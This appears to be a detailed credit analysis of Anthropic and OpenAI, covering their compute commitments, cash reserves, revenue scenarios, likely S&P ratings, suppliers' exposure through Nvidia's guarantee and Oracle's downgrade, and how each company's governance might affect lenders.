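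董 reported that Anthropic may be able to borrow another $77 billion through convertible notes from Amazon, Broadcom and Alphabet, Google's parent. Up to $42 billion of that would come from Broadcom and about $35 billion from the other two. If Anthropic borrowed all of it, its debt would rise to about $82 billion, excluding leases. The notes would be a valuable source of money if cash ran short, but Anthropic would then owe far more to the firms that also supply its chips and computing.

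### What is in the $900.9 billion?

Anthropic's commitments are contracts to buy or lease computing capacity and related infrastructure. The October 26 filing left the total blank, EconoTimes reported, so journalists added up the contracts and reached different totals. Anthropic published its own total a week later and raised it on November 10.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Cloud computing from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda |
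| Up to $750 billion | The same cloud contracts plus deals to lease chips |
| About $800 billion | Outsiders' estimates of everything in the October filing |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total on November 2 |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic's own total from November 10 |

Kahn gave the first two totals. Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion, and 鲍 put it at more than $800 billion. They may have added the $475 billion of cloud contracts to the $321 billion of leases that had not started by the end of June, for a total of $796 billion. Such leases totaled only about $50 billion six months earlier.

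About $186.2 billion of the $900.9 billion depends on conditions or on contracts that can end before the work starts, according to Radar Digital. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) listed $213.8 billion of this kind in the earlier total of $895.4 billion. The firm part grew from $681.6 billion to $714.7 billion between two filings eight days apart. At least some of the conditional contracts seem to be turning into firm ones, so a lender shouldn't assume that they will lapse.

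EconoTimes reported that Anthropic's $895.4 billion total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments. Adding them would bring the current figure to between $1.05 trillion and $1.08 trillion.

Kahn counted at least $389.9 billion in Anthropic's commitments to Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft. Microsoft's share is at least $47.2 billion and SpaceX's contract was for about $45 billion, which leaves roughly $300 billion for Amazon and Alphabet. Anthropic will also pay about $125.2 billion in rent over five years under its lease with Broadcom, according to Cape Fear Advisors. So nearly half of all the commitments are to the three companies that may also lend Anthropic the $77 billion.

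The payments run until 2045, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the schedule:

| Period | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

The hardest stretch is from late 2027 to 2030. The low average after 2030 is a little misleading because five-year leases that start in 2028 or 2029 will still be running in the early 2030s, and Anthropic will surely have signed new contracts by then.

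### How far does the money go?

At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion of liquidity, which includes cash, short-term investments and available credit. If its $15 billion credit line was entirely unused, cash and investments made up $131.6 billion, almost the same as in June. Anthropic therefore seems to have used very little cash in the third quarter.

The share sale in November nearly doubled that. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from the IPO and $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to seven companies, for a total of $117.6 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Underwriting fees were about $0.6 billion.

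(The press gave several other figures for the same sale. The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026) used the amount on the night of pricing, before the banks bought another 147 million shares. The highest figure, $119.5 billion, includes about $2 billion that went to existing shareholders.)

In total, Anthropic had about $264 billion to draw on. That is 3.7 times what it owes in the first 12 months and 58% of what it owes by the end of 2030. The total doesn't seem to include the option to borrow $77 billion, which would raise the share covered through 2030 to about 75%.

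The rest has to come from customers, new shares or new debt. The revenue needed to cover $117 billion a year depends on Anthropic's other costs. In the third quarter, those took 45% of revenue, which left 55% for computing. The last column compares the revenue needed with third-quarter revenue, which was $67.8 billion at an annual rate.

| Share of revenue left for computing | Revenue needed per year | Multiple of the third-quarter rate |
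|---|---|---|
| 40% | $293 billion | 4.3 |
| 55% (as in the third quarter) | $213 billion | 3.1 |
| 70% | $167 billion | 2.5 |

To average $213 billion a year over that period, revenue would have to grow by about 50% a year from autumn 2026. It grew by almost that much in the third quarter alone. But growth rates fall as companies get bigger, and Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that it expected its own growth to slow.

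Shareholders are counting on much more. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026), a data firm, calculated that a valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. The IPO valued the company at $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting all the shares it may still have to issue. Anthropic could therefore fall far short of its shareholders' expectations and still pay its suppliers and lenders.

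The table probably understates the bills. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more computing than it has ordered, and generating $213 billion of revenue would require a great deal of computing. If half of the payments outside the official total fell due before 2031, they would add about $25 billion a year.

If growth stopped, with revenue at $67.8 billion a year and other costs at their third-quarter level of about $31 billion a year, Anthropic would have $37 billion a year for computing. The shortfall would be about $34 billion in the first year and $80 billion a year after that, and $264 billion would cover it until the summer of 2030. If revenue fell by a third and other costs stayed the same, the money would last until the autumn of 2029.

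These rough sums assume that payments are spread evenly from late 2027, that Anthropic ends none of the conditional contracts and signs no new ones, and that banks would let a struggling company use its whole credit line. They suggest that Anthropic is very unlikely to run out of cash in the next two years, but a lender who buys a ten-year bond has to worry about what happens after that.

### Customers can leave, but the bills stay

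About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use. Many of them can cut their use or cancel with little or no notice, Kahn reported. But Anthropic has to pay for much of its computing capacity even if it goes unused.

By the end of June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. That is less than one quarter's revenue and would cover about 15% of the payments due in the year after September. To close the gap, Anthropic is offering lower prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. These contracts would make revenue safer, but the discounts would leave less of each dollar for computing.

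There is already some evidence of this danger. In early October the Chinese news site that published 许's article also reported in a headline that Meta had halved the number of staff using Claude and Microsoft had cut its Claude budget by a third. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had struggled in the third quarter because users disliked some of its models and OpenAI's had improved, and he expected growth to pick up in the fourth. If he is right on both counts, revenue can rise or fall within months depending on the quality of a single model, while the computing contracts run for years.

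Prices could also fall. If Anthropic had charged 10% less for the same usage in the third quarter, its revenue would have been $1.7 billion lower and its operating loss would have been $2.3 billion instead of $0.6 billion.

Anthropic's revenue is spread across many customers, which should give lenders some comfort. According to Sacra, more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September. They spent about $2.2 million each on average and together accounted for 74% of revenue. CoreWeave, by contrast, got most of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft. This breadth protects Anthropic if one customer leaves, but not if thousands leave together because a rival releases a better model.

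Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company has to order computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will have, EconoTimes reported. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not be able to pay. Amodei said Anthropic therefore planned around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts.

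That is probably cautious by a shareholder's standards, but if the forecasts are right, there is still about a one in ten chance that growth will be lower than planned. Only 1.4% of BBB companies default within five years, against 6% of BB companies. Anthropic could miss its plan without defaulting, because it has large reserves and could end some contracts. But with a one in ten chance of missing the plan, it would need those reserves to meet a BBB standard. Amodei was also speaking before the leases that had yet to start grew from $50 billion to $321 billion, and outsiders can't check whether the company still follows the same rule.

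### Do the bankers' arguments hold up?

钛媒体 reported in September that the bankers based their case on fast-growing revenue, large cash reserves and strong demand. Of these, the accounts best support the argument about cash. Anthropic has far more cash than debt and has spent little of what investors gave it. It could probably raise more, since selling new shares equal to 5% of the company would have brought in about $55 billion at the IPO price. Investors were keen enough in November that the company raised both the price and the number of shares on offer, although the shares fell 8.5% on their second day.

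Demand was strong in the third quarter. Anthropic would hardly have paid high prices for $5 billion of short-term computing if it already had enough. The purchase also shows an advantage of long contracts, because a company that commits to too little computing has to buy the rest at the market price. Still, high demand in 2026 is weak evidence about demand in 2029, when the payments will be much larger.

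Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $4.8 billion to $17 billion within six months, but the company had an operating loss in two of the three quarters. Growth helps bondholders only when it brings in more cash than it uses, and Anthropic expects to use a lot of cash for the foreseeable future.

A banker could also argue that Anthropic could stop spending on growth, an argument that helped SpaceX. Kahn reported that serving customers cost only $2.4 billion in the first half, about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue, while computing for research on future models cost $9.7 billion. The research figure probably includes other costs such as salaries, because the two figures add up to more than Anthropic's own ratio implies. On paper, Anthropic would be extremely profitable if it gave up research and just sold its existing models.

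In practice it would save much less, because Anthropic would still have to pay for much of the idle capacity and would lose customers as its models fell behind. The option to slow down is therefore worth more before a company signs contracts than after, and Anthropic has already signed most of the contracts that matter for the next four years.

### What the skeptics point to

Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, told Bloomberg in October that Anthropic had plenty of cash and that its current debt supported an investment-grade rating. But the rating would depend on how the agencies saw the company's payment schedule, short history and circular ties with suppliers, 董 reported.

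Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments are a serious problem, but their timing makes them less urgent. Only 8% is due in the first year, and half is due after 2030. Anthropic is most vulnerable from late 2027 to 2030, which falls partly within the three years that S&P usually forecasts. If agencies rate Anthropic in early 2027, their forecasts will cover 2027, 2028 and probably 2029, and will show the savings from the IPO shrinking each year.

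Anthropic can't quickly fix its short history. It doesn't yet have the seven years of results that S&P prefers, and nearly all its revenue to date came in 2025 and 2026. No one has seen how its customers behave in a recession.

More is known about free cash flow now than in June, when KBRA had to rate the company without that figure. It was positive in the first half, according to Mowshowitz's figures, but most of the leases had not yet begun, so it is a poor guide to 2028.

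The circular ties deserve more care, because they can both help and hurt a lender. The seven buyers in the November private placement were all companies that Anthropic buys from or depends on:

- Google and Nvidia paid $10 billion each.
- AMD paid $2.5 billion, as part of a larger promise it made when Anthropic agreed to buy its hardware.
- Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft paid $1 billion each.
- An arm of the chipmaker TSMC paid $500 million.

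Part of this money will go back to the same companies as payment for chips and computing. A skeptic would say that suppliers are funding purchases of their own products, which makes demand look stronger than it is. But suppliers provided only $26 billion, or 22%, of the $117.6 billion that Anthropic raised, and public investors provided the rest. Most of Anthropic's revenue also comes from thousands of businesses that have no stake in the company.

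The better objection is that if demand for AI fell, Google, Nvidia and Broadcom would all earn less just when Anthropic needed their help, so their funding could disappear.

On the other hand, the suppliers would lose a great deal if Anthropic failed. At the IPO price, Amazon's Anthropic shares and notes were worth about $289 billion and Google's shares about $147 billion. Both would have good reason to accept late payment or rewrite a contract rather than let Anthropic go bankrupt. Ordinary bondholders could benefit, but rating agencies don't usually give much weight to help that no one has promised.

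### What would S&P's method give?

Under S&P's published grid, Anthropic's rating could fall above or below the investment-grade line. The company now has far more cash than debt, so its financial risk would count as minimal. If S&P also called the business "fair", the starting point would be BBB or BBB-. If it called the business "weak", the starting point would be BB+. Because Anthropic has so much cash, its rating depends more on S&P's judgment of the business than on any figure in its accounts.

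Anthropic's credit looks weaker on forecast figures. The Broadcom lease arrangement alone, at about $25 billion of rent a year for five years, would count as roughly $103 billion of debt if it all started at once and S&P used a 7% discount rate. S&P treats lease rent as debt payments and doesn't deduct it from EBITDA. If Anthropic earned only enough to cover that rent, its EBITDA would be around $25 billion and its debt about 4.1 times as much, which S&P classes as aggressive financial risk. For a business S&P considers fair, that level of risk gives a starting point of BB-.

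Cash can offset this. If Anthropic still had $100 billion in the bank, its net debt would be close to zero and the lease would hardly affect the rating. But S&P generally doesn't subtract cash from debt when it considers a business weak, and Anthropic plans to spend the money. So Anthropic probably has its best chance of investment grade with an agency that rates its business at least fair and expects profits to grow before the cash runs down.

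### What lenders expect

Investors' expectations fell during the autumn. Blackstone at first thought that Anthropic could get an investment-grade rating. On October 30 the Financial Times reported that Blackstone was now telling investors to expect a rating below investment grade after the IPO, and that it expected one of the higher junk ratings.

Blackstone knows the company better than most outsiders because it lent money in the June chip deal and promised to lend more in October. It isn't a neutral judge, however. It wanted other lenders to share the risk of the second deal, and a low expected rating helps explain why the debt pays so much interest. But a better rating would make Blackstone's own loans worth more.

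The size of the IPO probably didn't change its view. By late October investors already expected Anthropic to raise about $100 billion, so the forecast of a junk rating allowed for most of the new cash.

On November 23 the Wall Street Journal reported that managers of large bond funds expected Anthropic to receive a rating in the BB range. According to International Business Times, their reasons were Anthropic's spending commitments and doubts about whether it would generate enough cash to support them. The BB range runs from BB+, one notch below investment grade, to BB-, three notches below.

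At least one of those managers seems to have overestimated how much is due soon. Craig Manchuck of Osterweis Capital Management asked how anyone could price a company that had committed to spend $900 billion over the next two years. Under the schedule, the two-year total is closer to $190 billion, if the payments after September 2027 are spread evenly. Investors who believe that $900 billion is due by 2028 will expect a worse rating than the accounts justify.

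The forecasts also aren't independent. KBRA's BB+ became public in early October, before Blackstone changed its view and the Journal published its report, and it gave everyone an obvious starting point.

SpaceX's bonds traded like a BB company's despite its higher ratings, so bond managers' talk of BB for Anthropic may be a better guide to the interest they would want than to what Moody's, S&P and Fitch will decide. But Anthropic, unlike SpaceX, gave no public sign before its listing that it had investment-grade ratings lined up. The agencies may have given it less encouraging private feedback, or it may not have asked for public ratings yet.

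None of the three rating agencies had published a rating of Anthropic by December 5, 2026, 16 days after its shares began trading. SpaceX had waited only six days for a rating. With roughly $250 billion in cash and short-term investments after the IPO, Anthropic doesn't need to sell bonds soon, and it could wait until the agencies have another quarter or two of results to assess.

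## Who depends on OpenAI's credit?

OpenAI has no public credit rating, but its suppliers have taken on hundreds of billions of dollars of debt, leases and guarantees on the assumption that it will pay its bills. Oracle, Nvidia and SoftBank are among the most exposed. OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, so outsiders have to judge it from its own announcements, leaks and estimates by firms such as PitchBook and the bank HSBC.

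### What is known about OpenAI's finances?

| Figure | Date | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $122 billion of new funding at a valuation of $852 billion | March 2026 | OpenAI |
| Revenue of about $2 billion a month | March 2026 | OpenAI |
| A credit line of about $4.7 billion, unused | March 2026 | OpenAI |
| Over $1.4 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure | Before March 2026 | OpenAI |
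| No profit until 2030 | January 2026 | OpenAI, through the press |
| More revenue from businesses than from consumers | August 2026 | OpenAI's comments to investors |
| Over $180 billion raised since its founding | September 2026 | PitchBook's count |
| A funding gap of $207 billion by 2030 | January 2026 | HSBC's estimate |

Revenue of $2 billion a month is $24 billion a year, and it has probably grown a lot since March. In September, 鲍 put annualized revenue for the AI labs at about $40 billion or more, without naming a lab. Anthropic had already reached $65 billion by then, so the figure may be OpenAI's, but it is weak evidence of OpenAI's revenue.

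OpenAI had raised about $64 billion by the end of January, according to *A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance* (Nolan, 2026). The March round brought the total to about $186 billion, which fits the PitchBook count in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley's big money is about to get a lot bigger*. About two thirds of the total came from that round, and not all of that was cash up front. SoftBank and Nvidia put in $30 billion each, according to Yahoo Finance Canada's *OpenAI Finalizes $110 Billion Funding at $730 Billion Value*. Amazon promised $50 billion but said $35 billion of it would follow only when certain conditions were met. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much cash it has left.

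The size of its commitments is just as unclear. The $1.4 trillion, which runs to 2033, mixes contracts with plans. In February CNBC reported that OpenAI had told investors to expect about $600 billion of computing costs through 2030. By August that looked low. In NVIDIA's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, the chipmaker put OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment, possibly rising to 16, which would be worth roughly $600 billion by itself. (These totals overlap with OpenAI's cloud contracts, since Oracle also fills its data centers with Nvidia chips, so adding them together would count some chips twice.)

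The forecast of no profit until 2030 predates most of these developments. If nothing else had changed, the March funding round would cover almost 60% of the funding gap HSBC projected for OpenAI, and business customers now bring in more revenue than consumers. But OpenAI has also signed a 20-year lease in Ohio, with rent starting in 2028, and it was still losing money in August. 2030 is therefore a reasonable guess for its first profit, but HSBC expected OpenAI to be short of money that year even with revenue of up to $213 billion.

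### How does Nvidia lend OpenAI its credit?

SB Energy, a developer owned by SoftBank, is building a data center campus in Pike County, Ohio, and will lease about 8 gigawatts of capacity there to OpenAI. The project requires a lot of borrowing, and lenders need to believe that OpenAI will still be paying rent in the 2040s. They know how to value land and buildings but were worried about the tenant, according to *NVIDIA's Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI's Ohio Data Center* (Burke, 2026). For the first 4.25 gigawatts, Nvidia took on much of the risk that OpenAI would fail to pay. Broadcom took on similar risk for the lenders financing Anthropic's chips.

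Nvidia guarantees a minimum value for the completed data centers. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI's rent. It is backing the buildings* describes the steps:

1. OpenAI becomes insolvent or stops paying rent.
2. SB Energy looks for a new tenant at the same price. If it can't find one, it tries to sell the site.
3. Nvidia pays the difference between what SB Energy recovers and the guaranteed minimum, up to $105 billion across all the leases.
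4. OpenAI owes Nvidia whatever Nvidia has paid.

Nvidia can also take over the lease, or wait up to a year while covering some of the project's costs. The guaranteed minimum covers data center, power and transmission costs, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap*. It doesn't cover the chips, which would cost OpenAI another $150 billion to $200 billion for each generation of equipment.

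OpenAI's promise to pay Nvidia back is worth little, because it matters mostly when OpenAI has run out of money. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) makes this point and raises the more serious problem of finding a new tenant after a default. Nvidia argues that it could find other tenants because so many companies use its chips. That is plausible in normal times, but as with Anthropic's chips, a default would probably come when demand was weak. Nvidia would then need someone to take over several gigawatts in rural Ohio, and nobody has ever had to find a new tenant for an AI campus of this size.

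The Ohio deal has greatly increased Nvidia's exposure. Earlier in the year, its guarantees for partners' leases came to at most $3.5 billion. By late October, its guarantees of all kinds had reached $118 billion, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Nvidia had paid nothing under them by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). The Ohio portion takes effect only as buildings open between 2028 and 2030.

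Nvidia could probably afford even the maximum payment, as it had revenue of $115.8 billion in a single quarter. But investors were uneasy about the first version of the deal. When reports in July put the possible guarantee at $250 billion, Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during the day, according to Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, denied that the deal was circular, arguing that OpenAI will pay the rent. But OpenAI (2026) said it would pay out of revenue, cash flow and "capital raised from investors", and Nvidia is one of its largest investors. Some of the rent may therefore come from Nvidia's money, although revenue should cover a larger share if OpenAI keeps growing.

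### What happens when OpenAI gets a good rating?

Nvidia's guarantee ends after 20 years, if OpenAI ends the lease under its terms, or when OpenAI achieves "a satisfactory credit rating", according to the filing quoted in Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026). Nvidia's August filing didn't define "satisfactory". The guarantee could end soon after OpenAI goes public if a BBB- from one agency is enough, but OpenAI might take a decade to qualify if it needs an A from two agencies.

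Suppose one group of buildings has a guaranteed minimum value of $30 billion, paid for with $24 billion of loans and $6 billion from shareholders. OpenAI fails before any of the loans have been repaid, and the buildings sell for $18 billion. These invented figures show who bears the loss:

| | Guarantee in force | Guarantee ended |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia pays | $12 billion | $0 |
| The project's shareholders lose | $0 | $6 billion |
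| Lenders lose | $0 | $6 billion |

The lenders start with a promise from Nvidia, one of the world's most profitable companies, but may end up relying on a tenant rated BBB-. In S&P's data, companies rated BBB- default within five years more than five times as often as companies rated A-, and Nvidia is rated higher than A-.

The bigger danger is a downgrade after the guarantee ends. As far as the announced terms show, it ends for good, so a cut to junk a year later wouldn't bring it back. Lenders can protect themselves in advance by charging more interest or by asking that OpenAI be required to hold its rating for several years before the guarantee ends. Rooprai and Bautzer report in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* that in August SB Energy had not yet decided how to split the financing between shares, loans and bonds, so lenders may still have room to negotiate.

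Nvidia would gain the most from an investment-grade rating for OpenAI, because it could free Nvidia from a guarantee to pay up to $105 billion. If OpenAI got the rating in 2027, the guarantee might never take effect.

### How did Oracle end up one notch above junk?

Oracle has no guarantor on this scale behind OpenAI. It sells business software and databases, a stable business that earned more than $20 billion in operating profit in the year to May 2026. In 2025 it signed a contract to supply OpenAI with 4.5 gigawatts of computing for about $300 billion over five years. Moody's soon warned about Oracle's dependence on a few AI customers. Finviz's *Moody's Ratings Flags Significant 'Counterparty Risk' For Oracle Corporation* reported that Moody's rated Oracle Baa2 with a negative outlook.

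S&P acted first, cutting Oracle from BBB to BBB- on July 9, 2026 and calling OpenAI a "key credit risk", according to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*. Oracle had $638 billion of contracted future revenue, and S&P estimated that OpenAI accounted for about half. Oracle receives that revenue only as it provides the computing, and it has to build or lease the data centers first.

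The cost has grown quickly. Oracle expected to spend $90 billion to $95 billion on buildings and equipment in fiscal 2027, which began in June 2026. S&P had previously assumed $60 billion. S&P's forecasts of free cash flow, as given in BondbloX's *Oracle downgraded to BBB- by S&P*, changed accordingly:

- **Fiscal 2027:** a deficit of nearly $42 billion, up from an earlier forecast of $24 billion
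- **Fiscal 2028:** a deficit of about $25 billion
- **Fiscal 2029:** positive

Oracle therefore needs about $67 billion from lenders and shareholders over two years. It already reports $129.5 billion of debt. Another estimate of the total is $168 billion, which probably includes leases that have started. Oracle also has the additional $260 billion of future leases and $13 billion of fixed purchase commitments, mostly for power, according to PPC Land's *S&P cuts Oracle to BBB- as AI buildout widens cash deficit*.

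Oracle's data center leases are the most worrying part because they last much longer than its contract with OpenAI. In late 2025 Oracle said that its upcoming leases ran for 15 to 19 years, while the OpenAI contract covers about five. Even if OpenAI pays every bill, Oracle will need it to renew or have to find other customers for another decade or more. S&P thinks that if OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle couldn't easily end the leases or find customers on similar terms. Oracle also has much less use for spare capacity than Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which could use it for their own services.

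S&P also expects cloud infrastructure to grow from 27% of Oracle's revenue in fiscal 2026 to almost 60% in fiscal 2028. It forecasts total revenue of about $144 billion that year, so cloud infrastructure would bring in roughly $85 billion. OpenAI's contract averages $60 billion a year. Payments may start lower and rise, but OpenAI could still provide more than half the revenue of Oracle's largest business.

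### Does Oracle deserve to be investment grade?

Kevin Koharki, an accounting professor at Purdue University, thinks S&P was too generous to Oracle. His article, *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call* (Koharki, 2026), quotes S&P analysts who said on a July call that Oracle's ratios were not investment grade at the time. They kept the rating because they expected Oracle to collect plenty of cash in the third, fourth and fifth years of its AI contracts. They also called Oracle a "show me" story and said they were always "playing catch up" with its spending plans.

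He also points out that in S&P's forecasts, Oracle's debt rises 412% between 2022 and 2028 but its interest rises only 271%. This implies that interest per dollar of debt falls by more than a quarter while Oracle's finances get worse. The difference may be innocent, because S&P counts leases as debt, and companies can add interest on a building under construction to the building's cost instead of reporting it as an expense. Still, the gap is large enough that S&P should explain it.

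Investors shared some of his doubts. In July, Oracle's ten-year bonds yielded about 6.5%, close to junk levels (Stanciuc, 2026, *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*). By September, insuring Oracle's debt against default for five years cost more than 2% of the insured amount a year, a level last seen in 2008. The rating also matters outside the bond market. Weeks before the downgrade, Oracle sued Wisconsin's utility regulator over new credit requirements for data center operators, Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service reported.

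The odds make S&P's position easier to defend. In rating Oracle, S&P forecasts that OpenAI will keep paying into the early 2030s. OpenAI doesn't have to be investment grade for that to be likely, since about 94% of BB companies go five years without defaulting. But a 6% chance of losing half its contracted revenue is a large risk for Oracle, which is itself one notch above junk. If OpenAI defaulted, Oracle would be more likely to fall to junk than to go bankrupt, because it can sell shares to raise money and its software business would survive.

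### SoftBank, CoreWeave and Microsoft

SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, is exposed to OpenAI both as one of its largest shareholders and as the owner of its Ohio landlord. S&P, which rated SoftBank BB+, changed its outlook to negative in March 2026 because of SoftBank's latest investment in OpenAI. SoftBank then tried to borrow $10 billion against its OpenAI shares. The Decoder reported that SoftBank settled for $6 billion because lenders struggled to value the shares. An OpenAI stock market listing would give the shares a daily price, so the delay of the listing to 2027 also hurts SoftBank.

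When S&P rated CoreWeave B+ in 2025, OpenAI accounted for about $11 billion of CoreWeave's $25.9 billion in contracted revenue. OpenAI and CoreWeave signed more contracts later that year.

Microsoft can absorb a much bigger loss than Oracle can. In January 2026 it said OpenAI made up about 45% of its $625 billion in contracted future revenue, or roughly $280 billion. That is not far below Oracle's exposure, but Microsoft has a AAA rating and large profits from other products. Even so, S&P thought a collapse of OpenAI would seriously hurt the biggest cloud companies.

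### Would a good rating for OpenAI make its suppliers safer?

A banker could argue that an investment-grade rating would help OpenAI and the companies that depend on it. OpenAI could borrow from many more lenders, so it would be less likely to miss a payment during a bad year. Its suppliers could also borrow more easily. Most banks still want an investment-grade customer or guarantor behind a loan for AI chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan*. With a BBB- rating, OpenAI could be that customer, and Nvidia and others wouldn't have to back it with their own credit.

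These benefits are small next to OpenAI's bills. An investment-grade rating would probably save OpenAI no more than about $1 billion a year on $50 billion of debt, while its contract with Oracle alone averages $60 billion a year. Borrowing the full $50 billion wouldn't cover one year of that contract, and OpenAI would then owe bondholders as well as Oracle. If OpenAI later failed, Oracle would have to share whatever was left with more creditors.

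A rating also can't create customers. According to a repost on traeai, S&P thought OpenAI's ability to pay depended on the AI boom continuing, OpenAI's models staying among the best, and investors continuing to provide money. If the boom ended, OpenAI's revenue would fall at the same time as demand for Oracle's data centers and Nvidia's chips. An agency would be counting the same strength twice if it rated OpenAI highly because strong suppliers support it, and then rated those suppliers highly because OpenAI is a good customer.

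A good rating would mostly give OpenAI more time for its revenue to catch up with its commitments. That can be valuable if revenue is only a year or two behind. If it never catches up, the rating makes the losses larger, because suppliers build more and lenders lend more before anyone stops. A public rating could also hurt suppliers. If S&P rated OpenAI B+, for example, an investment-grade rating for Oracle would be hard to justify, because half of Oracle's contracted revenue comes from OpenAI.

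### What rating could OpenAI get?

By early December 2026, none of the three main agencies had published a rating of OpenAI, and no private rating of it had become public, although KBRA's private rating of Anthropic had. S&P's comments about Oracle are the closest substitute. A company that needs a continuing boom and new money from investors fits S&P's description of a BB borrower, which "faces major ongoing uncertainties", much better than its description of a BBB one. Nvidia's guarantee also suggests that OpenAI falls short of investment grade, since lenders who considered it investment grade wouldn't need the guarantee.

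OpenAI looks weaker than Anthropic on most of what lenders care about. Anthropic has public accounts, about $250 billion in cash and short-term investments after its IPO, and probably more revenue. OpenAI has raised over $180 billion in total, has spent an unknown part of it, and can't expect money from an IPO before 2027. Its commitments may also come due sooner. Spread evenly from 2026 to 2033, its $1.4 trillion total is $175 billion a year, compared with about $117 billion a year for Anthropic in its most expensive period, although OpenAI's total includes plans it can still drop. OpenAI does have a huge consumer business as well as its business customers, and a successful IPO could close much of the gap in cash. But if bond investors expect a BB rating for Anthropic, they have little reason to expect a better one for OpenAI.

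## Could safety decisions, lawsuits or the control of a company affect its rating?

Both companies gave up sales in 2026 for safety reasons. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using them. OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release in October. Lenders therefore care who makes these decisions, how much income they can cost, and whether a court or regulator could force a company to give up more.

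### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must weigh other interests alongside its shareholders' returns. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these are the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains how the company divides votes and board seats:

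| Who holds the shares | General votes | Directors (of seven) | Claim on profits from these shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects four | No |
| A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% | Decides the other three | No |
| Public and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% | Can be outvoted on those three | Yes |
| Partners such as Amazon and Google | None | None | Yes |

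The trust's members are supposed to have no financial stake in Anthropic. They choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and expects the trust to run the company only after enough founders have left.

The investors can't elect a director against the founders' wishes. That has some advantages for bondholders, because shareholders can't force the company to borrow to pay for dividends or share buybacks. But shareholders also can't replace the directors if the company is using up its cash.

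### How would an agency judge that control?

In S&P's scoring, a company's ownership can count against it but never in its favor. S&P Global Ratings' *Methodology* (2024), which covers management and governance, lets analysts mark a company down if some owners have far more votes than their financial stake justifies and S&P thinks this could hurt creditors. The founders' special share is an extreme case because it carries a majority of the vote and no claim on profits.

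Anthropic can still get a neutral score, as boards without a track record usually do. S&P accepts a controlling owner who has no record of harming creditors, if the board or the managers are independent enough. Anthropic has borrowed too little to have much of a record, and the trust's four directors may count as independent. But Dario Amodei is chief executive and his sister Daniela chairs the board. S&P is unlikely to consider the two jobs truly separate, since it doesn't regard close relatives of executives as independent.

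S&P Global reviewed almost 4,500 of these assessments in 2024 and found that governance raised credit risk at a third of the companies, usually because owners put shareholders first. That concern hardly applies to Anthropic, but a lender might worry that its board will put safety ahead of income. But a public benefit purpose doesn't change a debt contract, so Anthropic must pay its lenders whatever its directors decide about a model.

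The precedents suggest that control alone won't keep a company out of investment grade. Moody's gave SpaceX Baa1 despite Musk's control, as Mealha reported, and S&P gave Meta AA- although Mark Zuckerberg controls its votes. Both companies could lose a notch and remain investment grade, though, and Anthropic may not have that room. If the rest of S&P's analysis pointed to BBB-, losing one notch for governance would lower Anthropic's rating to junk.

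Since OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has controlled OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and appointed its directors. The foundation initially held about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. Under OpenAI's agreement with Delaware's attorney general, directors deciding on safety and security must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the foundation can also stop a release. On paper, these rules give OpenAI's board less freedom than Anthropic's to protect income when a model looks unsafe.

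PitchBook described Anthropic, a single company, as structurally simpler than OpenAI, a group of entities. S&P can mark down a complex group if the complexity hides conflicts of interest. None of the three main agencies has published a governance score for either company, so all of this is inference from S&P's rules.

### What did Anthropic tell investors about safety?

Anthropic used 69,800 words, about 30% of its October filing, to describe risks (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). The two that matter most to lenders are that safety decisions can reduce sales and that an AI disaster could cost more than any insurer would cover.

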